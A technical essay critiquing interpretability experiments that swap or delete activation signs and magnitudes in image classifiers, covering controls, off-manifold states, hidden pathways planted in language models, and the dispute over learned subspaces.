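The output moves to C, as Yıldırım predicted. This makes it unlikely that the original result came from something peculiar to the pairs, such as A's photographs already resembling B's. But the new state is a mixed state of A and C. By the identity, it is as close to C as A's sizes are to C's sizes, and the prototype classifier would also switch from B to C. The control therefore repeats the main experiment with new partners and does not test the geometric explanation.

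GFNet's result with C as donor is also odd. Nothing in the state comes from B, yet GFNet outputs B's class in 12.0% of cases. If B and C were chosen independently, B's class should on average be no more likely than any other wrong class, whichever classes GFNet tends to confuse. The 25.5% of outputs that did not match C would be spread over 98 or more classes, giving B about 0.26%. The observed rate is about 46 times that, and B's class makes up almost half of the outputs that did not match C. The rates in PRISM2D are lower, but still about 6 and 17 times what one would expect.

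One possible reason is that C's class tended to resemble B's, although PRISM2D has about the same accuracy as GFNet and confused the two classes much less often. Another is a programming error that left B's signs in some of the states. If this had happened in 16% of the states, GFNet would have predicted B's class about 12% of the time. But its rate for C's class should then have dropped to about 63%, unless the C images were unusually easy to recognise.

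The other odd number suggests that they may have been. At layer 9, PRISM2D follows C in 84.3% of cases, above its clean accuracy of about 78%. Mixed states that correct the network's own mistakes can raise a rate above clean accuracy, but they should do so as often with B as with C, and the rate for B was only 75.9%. The two rates differ by about eight points, and with about 5,000 states for each, chance would produce a difference of only one or two.

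Yıldırım does not explain how the third images were chosen. If the experiment reused a small number of them, a few easy photographs could have raised the rate. A simple fix is to use the sign donor of the next pair as C, skipping cases where the classes match, so that nearly every image serves equally often as B and as C. The follow rates for B and C should then agree, and B's class should almost disappear from the outputs once C replaces B.

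### Controls that could separate learning from geometry

The most basic missing control is an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this kind of test generally. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions. In one example, linear probes predicted whether a film review was positive from each layer of BERT, a language model. The probes did much better than chance at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

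*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem with automatic scores for how understandable a network's features are. Features from random language models also seemed meaningful by these scores.

For sign swaps, an untrained network needs a different measure, because its accuracy is about 1% and its follow rate would therefore be about 1% regardless of the geometry. One could instead compare its 100 output scores for the mixed state with its scores for A and for B. One should first subtract the average scores over many images, because Godey and colleagues found that even an untrained transformer block makes its outputs slightly more alike than its inputs.

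If the scores in untrained networks move towards B's as strongly as in the trained one, the swap has not detected anything learned. With N untrained copies, of which k show an effect at least as strong as the trained network, the *Dead Salmons* paper gives the p-value

p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

Twenty copies are enough to reach 0.048, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

A second test keeps the trained network but makes the swap in randomly rotated coordinates. With a random rotation R, the mixed state is

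h̃ = R⁻¹( |R h_A| · sign(R h_B) )

For random vectors, the cosine with the sign donor would still be 0.64 after any rotation. If the follow rate is clearly lower in random coordinates than in the network's own, the signs of its individual units have a special role, and if the rate is just as high, they don't. This test needs no training and only a little extra computation.

The distance from B also needs its own control. Yıldırım suggests replacing A's sizes with resampled ones that have the same cosine with B's sizes, and leaves this to future work. The new state would be as far from B as before, but its sizes would not come from any photograph. If the follow rate stayed the same, A's particular sizes would have had no effect on it.

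One could also keep the distance fixed and change B's signs instead of its sizes. Flipping the signs of activations that make up 12.5% of B's total squared size gives a cosine of 1 − 2 × 0.125, or 0.75. This state can be compared with an ordinary mixed state that has the same cosine and all of B's signs, but not its sizes. If distance alone matters, the network should predict B's class equally often for both. If it does so more often for the ordinary mixed state, the signs matter beyond their effect on distance.

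Finally, one could swap signs between two photographs of the same class. Both donors then favour the same answer, so the network should give that answer about as often as it does for unaltered photographs. A much lower rate would mean that mixing itself disrupts the computation. The errors would be a baseline for the "other" outputs in the main experiment, where the donors belong to different classes.

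## Removing one part: which component the network needs

Every mixed state combines B's signs with A's sizes. If the output follows B, the signs had more influence than the sizes in that mixture, but the result doesn't show whether the network needs the signs when it processes an ordinary photograph, or whether it could do without the sizes. Deletion tests address these questions by removing the information one component carries about a picture, without adding anything from a second picture.

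### Sufficient, necessary or dispensable

A successful swap can suggest three different claims, each of which needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| B's signs are sufficient for B's class | Combine them with A's sizes | The output is B's class |
| A picture's signs are necessary for its class | Randomise the signs and keep the sizes | Accuracy falls to chance |
| A picture's own sizes are dispensable | Give every picture the same sizes and keep the signs | Accuracy stays the same |

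A component can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose two units have the values (3, 3) for a dog and (−1, −1) for a car, and the network outputs "dog" if their sum is positive and "car" otherwise. Copying either one of the dog's values into the car's state gives a sum of 2, so the output changes to "dog". But setting either unit to zero changes neither answer, because the other unit keeps the sum's sign the same.

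*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that patching and deletion measure different quantities when components add up to a score. Patching changes the score by the difference between a component's values for the two inputs (4 in this example), while deletion changes it by the component's value for the current input (1 for the car). Either change can be large when the other is small.

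A component can also be necessary without being sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes a circuit in which one neuron depends on both "Nobel" and "Peace". Corrupting either word breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one when both are corrupted does not repair it.

A swap is also a poor test of necessity because it adds evidence for another class. After a phase swap that combines image A's magnitudes with image B's phases, PRISM2D predicts A's class in less than 1% of cases. This could be because A's phases are missing or because B's phases favour B's class. Randomising the phases instead removes A's phases without adding evidence for B's class.

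Even a clear result supports only a limited conclusion. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If changing some activations makes the model refuse, this shows that changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they are *the* refusal mechanism.

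### The deletion tests of June 2026

Yıldırım defines three deletion tests and scores them by how often the network still names the picture's own class. For real activations they are:

- *Mean magnitude:* h̃ = m · sign(h), where m is the average of |h| over a batch of images, computed separately for each position
- *Unit magnitude:* h̃ = sign(h)
- *Random phase:* h̃ = |h| · r, where r is a random sign

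For complex numbers, h/|h| replaces sign(h), and r is a random angle.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with mean magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM2D and GFNet | about 78% | near 78% |
| ViT-B/16 | about 93% | above 90% |
| ResNet-50 | about 93% | near chance |

Randomising the phases reduced accuracy from 78% to about 2%, with chance at 1%.

Three of the four networks therefore have little need for the sizes that distinguish one picture from another. This is better evidence than the correlation of 0.6 between two images' sizes, which could not show whether a network used the differences.

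However, the comparison with random phases may be uneven. Yıldırım states that the random-phase test changes all sites at once, but does not state this for the mean-magnitude test. If that test changed one site at a time, later blocks could compute new sizes from the intact signs. Khemais notes a similar effect in language models, where later layers partly compensate when an attention layer is deleted. High accuracy after a single deletion would show that the network does not need the original sizes at that site, but it may still use sizes elsewhere.

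### What the average leaves in place

Replacing sizes with their batch mean removes the differences between pictures but keeps those between units. If one channel typically has a size of 10 and another a size of 1, they still do after the replacement. The mean also preserves the layer's overall scale and any typical layout, such as larger activations near the centre of the grid.

Unit magnitude, which sets all sizes to one, removes all of this as well. If the activations are Gaussian, averaging the sizes leaves a cosine of 0.80 with the original state, whatever the units' typical sizes are. Unit magnitude gives the same cosine only if every unit has the same typical size. If a tenth of the units are typically ten times as large as the rest, the cosine drops to 0.46. Changing the overall scale can do further damage in networks with residual connections, because later blocks add their output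 to a sum that is now too small or too large.

So the two tests can give different results, and Yıldırım's account of unit magnitude is inconsistent. The introduction lists it as a way of destroying phase and reports that it reduces accuracy to chance, but by the study's own definition it keeps phase and destroys magnitude. The results include no separate figure for it. If accuracy does fall to chance, phase alone is not enough, and the networks need the typical size of each unit. The mean-magnitude result would still hold, but only for the sizes specific to each picture.

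The mean-magnitude test also has a small leak, because each image in a batch of n contributes 1/n of the average used for it. This hardly matters in a batch of several hundred, but taking the averages from a separate set of photographs would avoid the problem.

### Why ResNet-50 fails the same test

Yıldırım attributes ResNet-50's failure to the ReLU, because the magnitudes contain the signal after it. The four units from the earlier ReLU example show this. Before the ReLU, the dog photo gives (3, 1, −2, −4) and the car photo gives (−1, 2, 5, 1). The first two units add up to the dog score and the last two to the car score. The table shows what the readout receives when each magnitude is replaced with its average over the two photos.

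| Sizes averaged | Dog photo | Car photo | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | (3, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 5, 1) | dog, car |
| Before the ReLU | (2, 1.5, 0, 0) | (0, 1.5, 3.5, 2.5) | dog, car |
| After the ReLU, zeros stay zero | (1.5, 1.5, 0, 0) | (0, 1.5, 2.5, 0.5) | dog, car |
| After the ReLU, zeros count as positive | (1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 0.5) | tie for both |

In the last row, the two photos produce identical states. So would every other photo in the batch, and any network's accuracy would therefore fall to chance, however it had learned to represent the class. Yıldırım describes the sign after a ReLU as always positive, which suggests that the test used this convention. If so, ResNet-50's architecture guarantees that its accuracy falls to chance, just as it guarantees that a sign swap fails at this site.

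If the code instead left zeros at zero, it preserved the pattern of active and inactive units. The collapse would then mean that ResNet-50 needs more than this pattern and the typical size of each unit's activation.

Under either convention, the signs before the ReLU and the sizes after it encode which units are active. A network can therefore work without a component at one site but need it one step later, so it makes little sense to call a whole network "magnitude-based". A fair comparison with ViT would require averaging ResNet-50's sizes before the ReLU. Yıldırım moved the sign swap to that site but reports no mean-magnitude result for it.

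### Earlier work on active and inactive units

Researchers had already asked how much of a ReLU network's information lies in which units are active. A ReLU multiplies its input by a gate, which is 1 if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, used this to separate the gates from the weights. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and froze its gates. They then trained a second network of the same design from random weights, using the frozen gates in place of its own.

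| Gates in the second network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| From a trained network | 79.7% |
| From a random network | 67.1% |
| Its own, as in ordinary training | 80.3% |

When they copied the gates from an early stage of the first network's training, accuracy was 72%, and it rose with each later stage. They concluded that the gates store almost all the useful information.

But random gates already gave 67%, so learning the gates contributed only about 13 points. The second network also received the picture and could learn to use sizes in its own way. The experiment shows that a network can learn to classify well with another network's gates, but not that the first network could have done without its sizes.

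Jung, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations*, came closer to a deletion test. In research from 2020, they replaced the activations after a ReLU in trained networks with 1 for every active unit and 0 for every inactive one, without retraining. They multiplied the pattern by one constant per layer to restore the scale. This unit-magnitude test removes the differences in size among a layer's active units but keeps the zeros.

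In small networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed close to normal when the activation sizes in the last convolutional layer were replaced, but dropped when those in the middle layers were. VGG16, tested on ImageNet, also kept much of its accuracy when the test was applied to the last layer, but its accuracy fluctuated across earlier layers. Late in these networks, knowing which units were active was largely enough to identify the class. In the middle layers, the networks also needed the activation sizes, though perhaps only the typical size for each unit, which this test also removes.

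### Flipping signs and randomising sizes

*The Sign Code* reports a larger set of deletion tests than Yıldırım's study. Göring and colleagues trained a fully connected network on photographs of house numbers and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained each network separately with ReLU, its smooth relatives GELU and SiLU, and tanh, which is symmetric around zero. Both tasks have ten classes, so chance accuracy is about 10%.

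Accuracy fell to about chance in all eight networks when each unit's sign was flipped with 20% probability in every hidden layer and the errors could spread through the network.

To randomize the sizes, they recorded the signs at every layer in an unaltered run, then replaced the sizes with the absolute values of draws from a standard Gaussian and restored the recorded signs at each layer. The ResNet-18s still reached 93 to 95%, about as high as normal. The fully connected networks did much worse unless they used tanh.

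| Activation function | Lowest possible output | Loss of accuracy, fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | about 36 points |
| GELU | −0.17 | about 34 points |
| SiLU | −0.28 | about 32 points |
| tanh | −1 | about 2 points |

The middle column helps explain the losses. Göring and colleagues count an inactive ReLU unit as negative, so replacing its size turns a zero into a negative number, on average −0.80, which no ReLU can output. Negative GELU and SiLU units also usually get sizes far beyond their normal range. In these networks, a unit's sign partly predicts its size, and the random replacement removes that predictable part too. The losses therefore do not show that the networks needed the exact sizes.

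A fairer replacement keeps each unit's sign but sets its size to the unit's average for that sign. Göring and colleagues made this replacement in the last hidden layer of 360 fully connected SiLU networks. In networks that were wide and deep enough, it left the answer unchanged for more than 90% of images.

#### What restoring the signs hides

In one test, a flipped sign changes everything the later layers compute. In the other, an altered size can't change any later sign, because the experimenter restores those signs. Göring and colleagues designed the tests this way to find out whether sizes matter once all the signs are fixed.

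But randomizing the sizes in every layer tests no more than randomizing them in the last hidden layer. A fully connected network computes its class scores from that layer alone, and in this test the layer always has the recorded signs and fresh random sizes, whatever the earlier layers computed. The same is true of ResNet-18 if the replacement includes the output of its last block. The 93 to 95% is therefore evidence about the readout, but it doesn't show whether earlier layers need sizes to compute the right signs.

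Yıldırım's mean-magnitude test is more demanding in this respect, because the later layers must compute their own signs from the altered state. But it alters the activations less, because it keeps each unit's typical size.

#### Signs that differ within a class

Göring and colleagues also tested necessity through training, by adding a penalty whenever two images of the same class had similar patterns of active units. The fully connected networks with ReLU, GELU and SiLU still reached at least 97% accuracy on the training images. On new images, the SiLU network reached only about 40%, compared with roughly 80% without the penalty. It could memorise images without a shared pattern for each class, but it generalised poorly. The penalty acts on the values before the activation function, so it may have disturbed the sizes too. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that it may affect related properties.

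#### Is this independent support?

The networks, images and interventions all differ from Yıldırım's, but the results agree that near the output, the signs of the activations, combined with generic sizes, are often enough to identify the class. These results also do not contradict the collapse in ResNet-50, because counting inactive units as negative preserves the pattern that the June test may have erased.

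The supporting evidence does not cover depth or ViT-B/16. All the images were small and came from simple benchmarks. Göring and colleagues list vision transformers among the architectures where signs have a causal role, but they report flips and replacements only for the other two architectures.

### Comparing equal distortions

Networks tolerate damage to the sizes of activations but not to their signs, and both studies infer from this that signs are important. The comparison is fair only if both kinds of damage move the activations equally far, and usually they don't. Reducing a random vector to its signs turns it by only 37 degrees, as Anderson and Berg calculated, while randomising its signs turns it by 90 degrees.

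The prototype classifier from the previous section has no special sign code, yet it would reproduce the June pattern. With average sizes, an image has a cosine of about 0.80 with its own prototype and about 0 with the others, so accuracy stays near 100%. With random signs, the cosine with every prototype is about 0, and accuracy falls to 1%. One would therefore expect a collapse like the trained networks' fall to 2% from almost any representation with positive and negative values.

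A fairer experiment would match the distortions. Flipping a random share α of the signs leaves a cosine of 1 − 2α with the original state. For Gaussian activations with equal typical sizes, this gives the following pairs:

| Damage to sizes | Share of signs to flip for the same cosine | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace each with the unit's average | 10% | 0.80 | 37° |
| Replace each with a random size | 18% | 0.64 | 50° |
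| Reverse their order, so the largest becomes the smallest | 34% | about 0.33 | 71° |

By this measure, the main comparison in *The Sign Code* is nearly fair within a single layer but not across layers. Within a layer, flipping 20% of the signs distorts the state about as much as fully randomizing the sizes. But if new flips at each layer removed 40% of the remaining similarity, the cosine would fall to 0.6⁸, or about 0.02, after eight layers, while restoring the signs keeps it near 0.64 throughout the run with random sizes. Making each change at a single site and letting the rest of the network run freely in both cases would remove this difference.

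Even then, a network might be more sensitive to flips for reasons other than a sign code, for example because flips produce stranger states. Instead of comparing signs with sizes, one can compare flips of two different sets of signs. If activations are Gaussian, the half with the smallest magnitudes accounts for only 7% of the total squared size. Flipping every sign in that half leaves a cosine of 0.86, the same as flipping a random 7% of all signs. If the network relies on a code in which every sign counts equally, flipping half the signs should do far more damage than flipping 7%. If accuracy is the same in both cases, it depends on how far the state has moved, and the signs of small activations matter little.

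## Mixed states that the network never produces by itself

Swaps and deletion tests both give the later layers a state that no photograph produced. Those layers learned only from natural states, which arise when the network processes real images. Their response to any other state is a by-product of training and may rely on units that play no part in classifying photographs. The fourth premise of the argument from swapping is that the network handles mixed and natural states in the same way.

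### Why swaps leave the natural distribution

Suppose a layer has two activations, and the natural states of one class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take two states from this disc, c + u and c + v, and combine the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other:

h̃ = c + (u₁, v₂)

The mixed state (u₁, v₂) lies at a distance of √(u₁² + v₂²) from the centre. If the first state is at the right edge of the disc, u = (r, 0), and the second is at the top, v = (0, r), this distance is √2 · r. The mixed state is then about 41% farther from the centre than the farthest natural state of the class, although each of its coordinates has a value that occurs naturally.

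Grant and colleagues, who give this proof, extend it to other shapes. Suppose no coordinate swap ever leads out of a set of states. One can then build any combination of naturally occurring values by starting from a state with the right first value, swapping in the second value from a state that has it, and so on. The set must therefore contain every such combination. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes do. (Some non-convex sets, such as a rectangular grid of points, also qualify.)

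The same reasoning applies to sign swaps if we treat a state's sizes as one coordinate and its signs as the other. Sign swaps stay within the natural states only if every natural set of sizes can occur with every natural pattern of signs. A disc centred on zero meets this condition, because changing signs only reflects a point within the disc. Two classes with separate discs usually don't meet it. If dogs lie within 0.5 of (3, 1) and cars within 0.5 of (−1, −3), combining a typical dog's sizes with a car's signs gives (−3, −1), which is 2.8 from the centre of the car disc and farther from the dog disc.

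Such departures from natural activations are common. Grant and colleagues tested three popular interventions on large language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses them as a few active features), and swapping activations along learned directions. All three produced states that differed more from natural ones than comparable natural states differed from each other.

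Yıldırım reports no such measurement for the mixed states, but infers from the high "other" rate at block 0 of ResNet-50 that the state there is "off-manifold", or outside the natural range. Yıldırım also asserts, without measuring it, that states with average magnitudes stay on the manifold. The "other" rate can reveal only unnatural states that produce an "other" prediction. An unnatural state that leads to the expected class by an unusual route counts as a success.

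### A unit that no natural input activates

Grant and colleagues construct a small circuit in which this happens. Four activations feed into three ReLU units:

- Unit 1 = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)
- Unit 2 = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)
- Unit 3 = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The circuit adds up the three units and outputs class A if the sum is positive and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each of B's states.

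| State | Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

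The output changes to A in both cases. In case 2, the change comes through unit 1, which natural A states also use. In case 1, it depends entirely on unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural states. Unit 3 is a hidden pathway, a computation that only an artificial state triggers. Someone who saw only the outputs would count both cases as successes and might conclude that the circuit uses the added vector to represent the difference between A and B.

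As a check, Grant and colleagues move the altered state to the nearest point on the line between A's two natural states. The output no longer changes to A, which they take as confirmation that the original effect came from the departure from natural states. But that point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of A's two states, and the circuit assigns it a sum of zero, so it would classify the average A as B. In case 2, the altered state moves to the same point and the output also stops changing to A, although the original change came through a unit that A uses naturally. An average of natural states can itself be unnatural, so Yıldırım's states with average magnitudes need a measurement too.

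Hidden pathways may also matter only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a fourth number for context. The altered case 1 still gives A when this number is 0 but gives C when it is 0.9, although natural A and B states keep their usual classes. An intervention that succeeds on one set of inputs may therefore fail on another because of the same hidden unit.

#### A sign swap with the same problem

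The circuit uses an added vector, but sign swaps can fail in the same way. Return to the dogs near (3, 1) and the cars near (−1, −3), and suppose the network outputs "car" if either of two later units is active:

- Unit P = ReLU(−x₂ − 2)
- Unit Q = ReLU(−x₁ − 2)

Every car photo activates P, no dog photo does, and no photo of either kind activates Q. With a dog's sizes and a car's signs, the state is near (−3, −1), where P is inactive and Q is active, so the output is "car". With a car's sizes and a dog's signs, the state is near (1, 3), where both units are inactive, so the output is "dog". The follow rate is 100% in both directions, but every "car" output from a mixed state comes from Q, which the network does not use to recognise real cars.

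The swap produces a −3 that never occurs naturally because the first activation is around 3 when positive and around −1 when negative. Real activations can be lopsided in this way, including those just before a ReLU.

### When an unnatural state does no harm

Some departures make no difference to later computation. If the next step multiplies the state h by a matrix W, adding any vector v for which Wv = 0 leaves the result unchanged:

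W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

The null-space of a matrix W is the set of vectors that W maps to zero. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to all the remaining layers together. A change belongs to the behavioural null-space if it does not affect the output for any state under consideration.

In one example, later layers depend only on the signs of the activations in a subspace. Suppose one activation is 1 for one group of inputs and 5 for another, and a second activation varies with it. Replacing the 5 alone with a 1 creates a pair of values that never occurs naturally. But this is harmless because both numbers are positive, so the change doesn't affect the later layers.

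If later layers depended only on the signs of an entire layer's activations, unnatural sizes would not matter in a sign swap. The mixed state has B's signs, so the later layers would compute exactly what they compute for B. But the sign swap is meant to test whether later layers rely on signs. It would be circular to dismiss the worry about unnatural sizes by assuming that they do, and then to cite the follow rate as evidence for that assumption.

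A stricter measurement can avoid this circularity. If later layers use only signs, the mixed state must reproduce all of B's class scores, not just the winning class, whichever image supplies the sizes. One could keep B's signs, take sizes from a hundred different photographs, and measure how much the scores differ from B's own. If they barely differed, this would show directly that the unnatural sizes have little effect on the output, which Yıldırım's top-class counts cannot show.

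Even identical scores would not settle every claim because, as Grant and colleagues point out, a change can be harmless to the final output and still alter the computation in between. For example, later layers might correct a disturbance from an early swap. This matters for claims about depth because they concern what particular layers do.

### Does distance reveal the wrong route?

One safeguard is to measure how far a mixed state lies from natural ones and distrust the result if it is too far. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this in a language model by comparing each altered state's direction and length with the natural variation across 3,000 trials. It also includes a control position in the text where the interventions moved the activations about as far but had much less effect on the model's stated confidence. This is good evidence that general disruption did not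 cause the effect, but a hidden pathway could exist at only one of the two positions. The length measure would also be no help with sign swaps, which never change the state's length.

The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags states by their Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the natural spread in each direction. It labels a flagged departure harmless if its effect is below 10% of the original difference in output, and pernicious otherwise. Under this rule, every successful sign swap with a flagged state would count as pernicious, even if it worked through the route the network naturally uses. The default threshold of 2 is also hard to interpret in a large layer. For Gaussian activations with 768 entries, a natural state typically has a distance of √768, or about 28.

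#### Planting pathways to get a known answer

Such measures are hard to evaluate because researchers normally don't know which successes came about through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations.

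In one task, the models completed phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the other, they continued sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Each planted unit was a ReLU with its threshold just above the highest input it received on any test sentence, so it stayed at zero on all of them and did not change the model's answers. An intervention could still push the unit's input over the threshold.

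Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions depended on the pathways by switching the pathways off. If an intervention produced the expected word only with the pathways on, it had worked through the wrong mechanism.

They then tested whether various measures could separate these wrong-route successes from genuine ones. The table gives the probability that a measure ranks a random wrong-route success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks.

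| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural state | Clamping later neurons |
|---|---|---|
| New silent units | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 |
| Extra input to one existing neuron | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 |
| Extra input to 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 |
| Extra input to 128 neurons, all kept within their natural ranges | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 |

Distance from natural states was often worse than guessing at identifying genuine successes, because wrong-route successes tended to lie closer to natural states than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can tip the decision through a planted pathway, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger one. Mahalanobis distance did better in some cases and worse in others. So even if Yıldırım's mixed states were close to natural ones, this would be weak evidence that they work through the natural route.

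#### Clamping the later neurons

In the clamping test, Liu and Chen first recorded the range of each later neuron in ordinary runs that ended in the same word. They then repeated the intervention while keeping each of these neurons within its range, and measured how much of the preference for that word disappeared. If the decision relied on neurons outside their usual range, clamping should remove much of that preference.

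The test works well for the first three kinds of pathway, partly by design. For new silent units, the natural range is zero, so clamping is almost the same as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen define a wrong-route success. The last row is a harder test because every neuron has a normal value and only the combination is unusual. Moving the later activations towards similar natural ones before clamping raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most settings with the three larger models. On the he-or-she task, the scores were only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B.

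#### Models without planted pathways

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the unmodified models. In each model and task, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on out-of-range neurons for more than a typical natural margin between the two words.

They also searched for directions that avoid the main direction carrying the relevant information. One would expect this search to use hidden pathways if the model had any. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one further main component excluded, none of the 2,232 successes relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 successes on the is-or-are task (about 32%) did, and the share was about 30% with four components excluded. All of these cases occurred at the last word of the phrase and involved ordinary neurons with extreme values, not silent units that had become active.

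The Qwen cases are only candidates for wrong-route successes. Without a planted pathway, nobody can switch off the suspected route, and clamping can exaggerate its importance if later layers react to the clamping itself. The low rates elsewhere do not rule out wrong-route successes, because in the models with planted pathways the same criterion caught 80 to 94% of them in the first three rows of the table but at most 2.6% in the last row. The results make out-of-range neurons an unlikely explanation for most standard interventions on these tasks, but unusual combinations of normal values could have gone undetected.

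### What a test on image networks would need

The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia do not apply directly to Yıldırım's swaps. Liu and Chen tested language models with two possible answers and altered the activations at one word. A sign swap in ViT-B/16 covers all 197 tokens and can change roughly half of the signs if the two images' signs are unrelated, so it has many more chances to create unusual combinations.

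An equivalent test could plant units after the swapped layer, with thresholds above every value that occurs for the training photographs. After checking that these units also stay inactive on the validation photographs, one would repeat the swaps with the planted pathways on and off. This would show whether sign swaps trigger such pathways and whether clamping detects them, but not how common they are in the original network.

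Clamping the original network is the more direct test, but several details would have to change:

- **Ranges:** ImageNet-100 has about 1,270 training photographs per class. Liu and Chen exclude the most extreme 0.1% at each end of a neuron's range, which here would be a single photograph. In a convolutional network, one could pool values from different locations to get a more stable estimate.
- **Positions:** Liu and Chen clamp only the neurons at the last word. A ViT would need clamping at every patch token as well as the class token, because patches can still pass information to the class token in later blocks. Unusual attention patterns would need a separate check.
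- **Scores:** With 100 classes instead of two, the test should report all three rates before and after clamping, not just a margin between A and B.

If each neuron has a narrow range for cars, clamping a state to those ranges may itself make the network output "car", even if the state had little to do with cars. Clamping ordinary dog photographs to the ranges for cars could test this. If many of them are then classified as cars, it would be safer to use ranges taken from all classes together.

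The test is most informative in early and middle blocks, where many non-linear steps remain. Suppose ViT's follow rate at some block is 60%. If it stays near 60% when units are clamped to ranges from all classes, out-of-range units cannot explain the result. If it falls to 10% while accuracy on unaltered photographs stays normal, most of the apparent sign code at that block depends on activity that photographs don't produce.

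### The dispute over learned subspaces

Methods that search for the component to swap made hidden pathways a prominent concern. One such method, distributed alignment search, learns the relevant directions from the network's outputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how such a search can succeed without finding anything the network uses.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is their sum with weights 0, 2 and 1. The first unit varies but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant, and only the third carries x to the output.

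Suppose x is 1 and the donor's number is 5. Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and the output 5. Swapping along the diagonal direction between the first two units instead adds half of the first unit's difference of 4 to each of them, which gives (3, 2, 1) and the output 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The output is the same, although the third unit still holds 1, because the swap used the difference in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit, which affects the output.

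Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and ends with John giving something to an unnamed person, the model usually completes it with "Mary". Swapping activations along a learned direction among the 3,072 neurons of one layer reduced the preference for the right name by 46.7%, but swapping the activations of all the layer's neurons did not reduce it. These neurons feed into only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the independent directions are disconnected. Removing the disconnected part of the learned direction lowered the effect to 13.5%. For a direction in the model's running sum of activations, the same removal lowered the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

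#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". Natural activations often vary in directions that do not affect the next layer, so a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part. When they remove this part from the third unit's direction in the copying network, the output falls from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject a direction that everyone agrees is correct.

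That figure depends on whether the direction is rescaled to length one after part of it is removed, since the removal shortens it. Wu and colleagues use the shortened vector, while Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction of length one. The table gives the outputs under both conventions.

| Direction swapped | Whole direction | Connected part, shortened | Connected part, rescaled to length one |
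|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Diagonal of the first two units | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

With the shortened vector, the test penalises the correct direction more than the misleading one, and after rescaling both pass, so the test does not reliably distinguish the misleading direction from the correct one in this network under either convention. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden units exchanges the roles of the two directions. The evidence from GPT-2 is more informative because the whole-layer swap gives a separate reason for suspicion.

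Wu and colleagues also question that evidence. The suspicious direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components may contribute to the same decision, so a component that consistently shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the predicted name. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned a direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may fit only that pair, and that a search needs many training examples and separate test examples.

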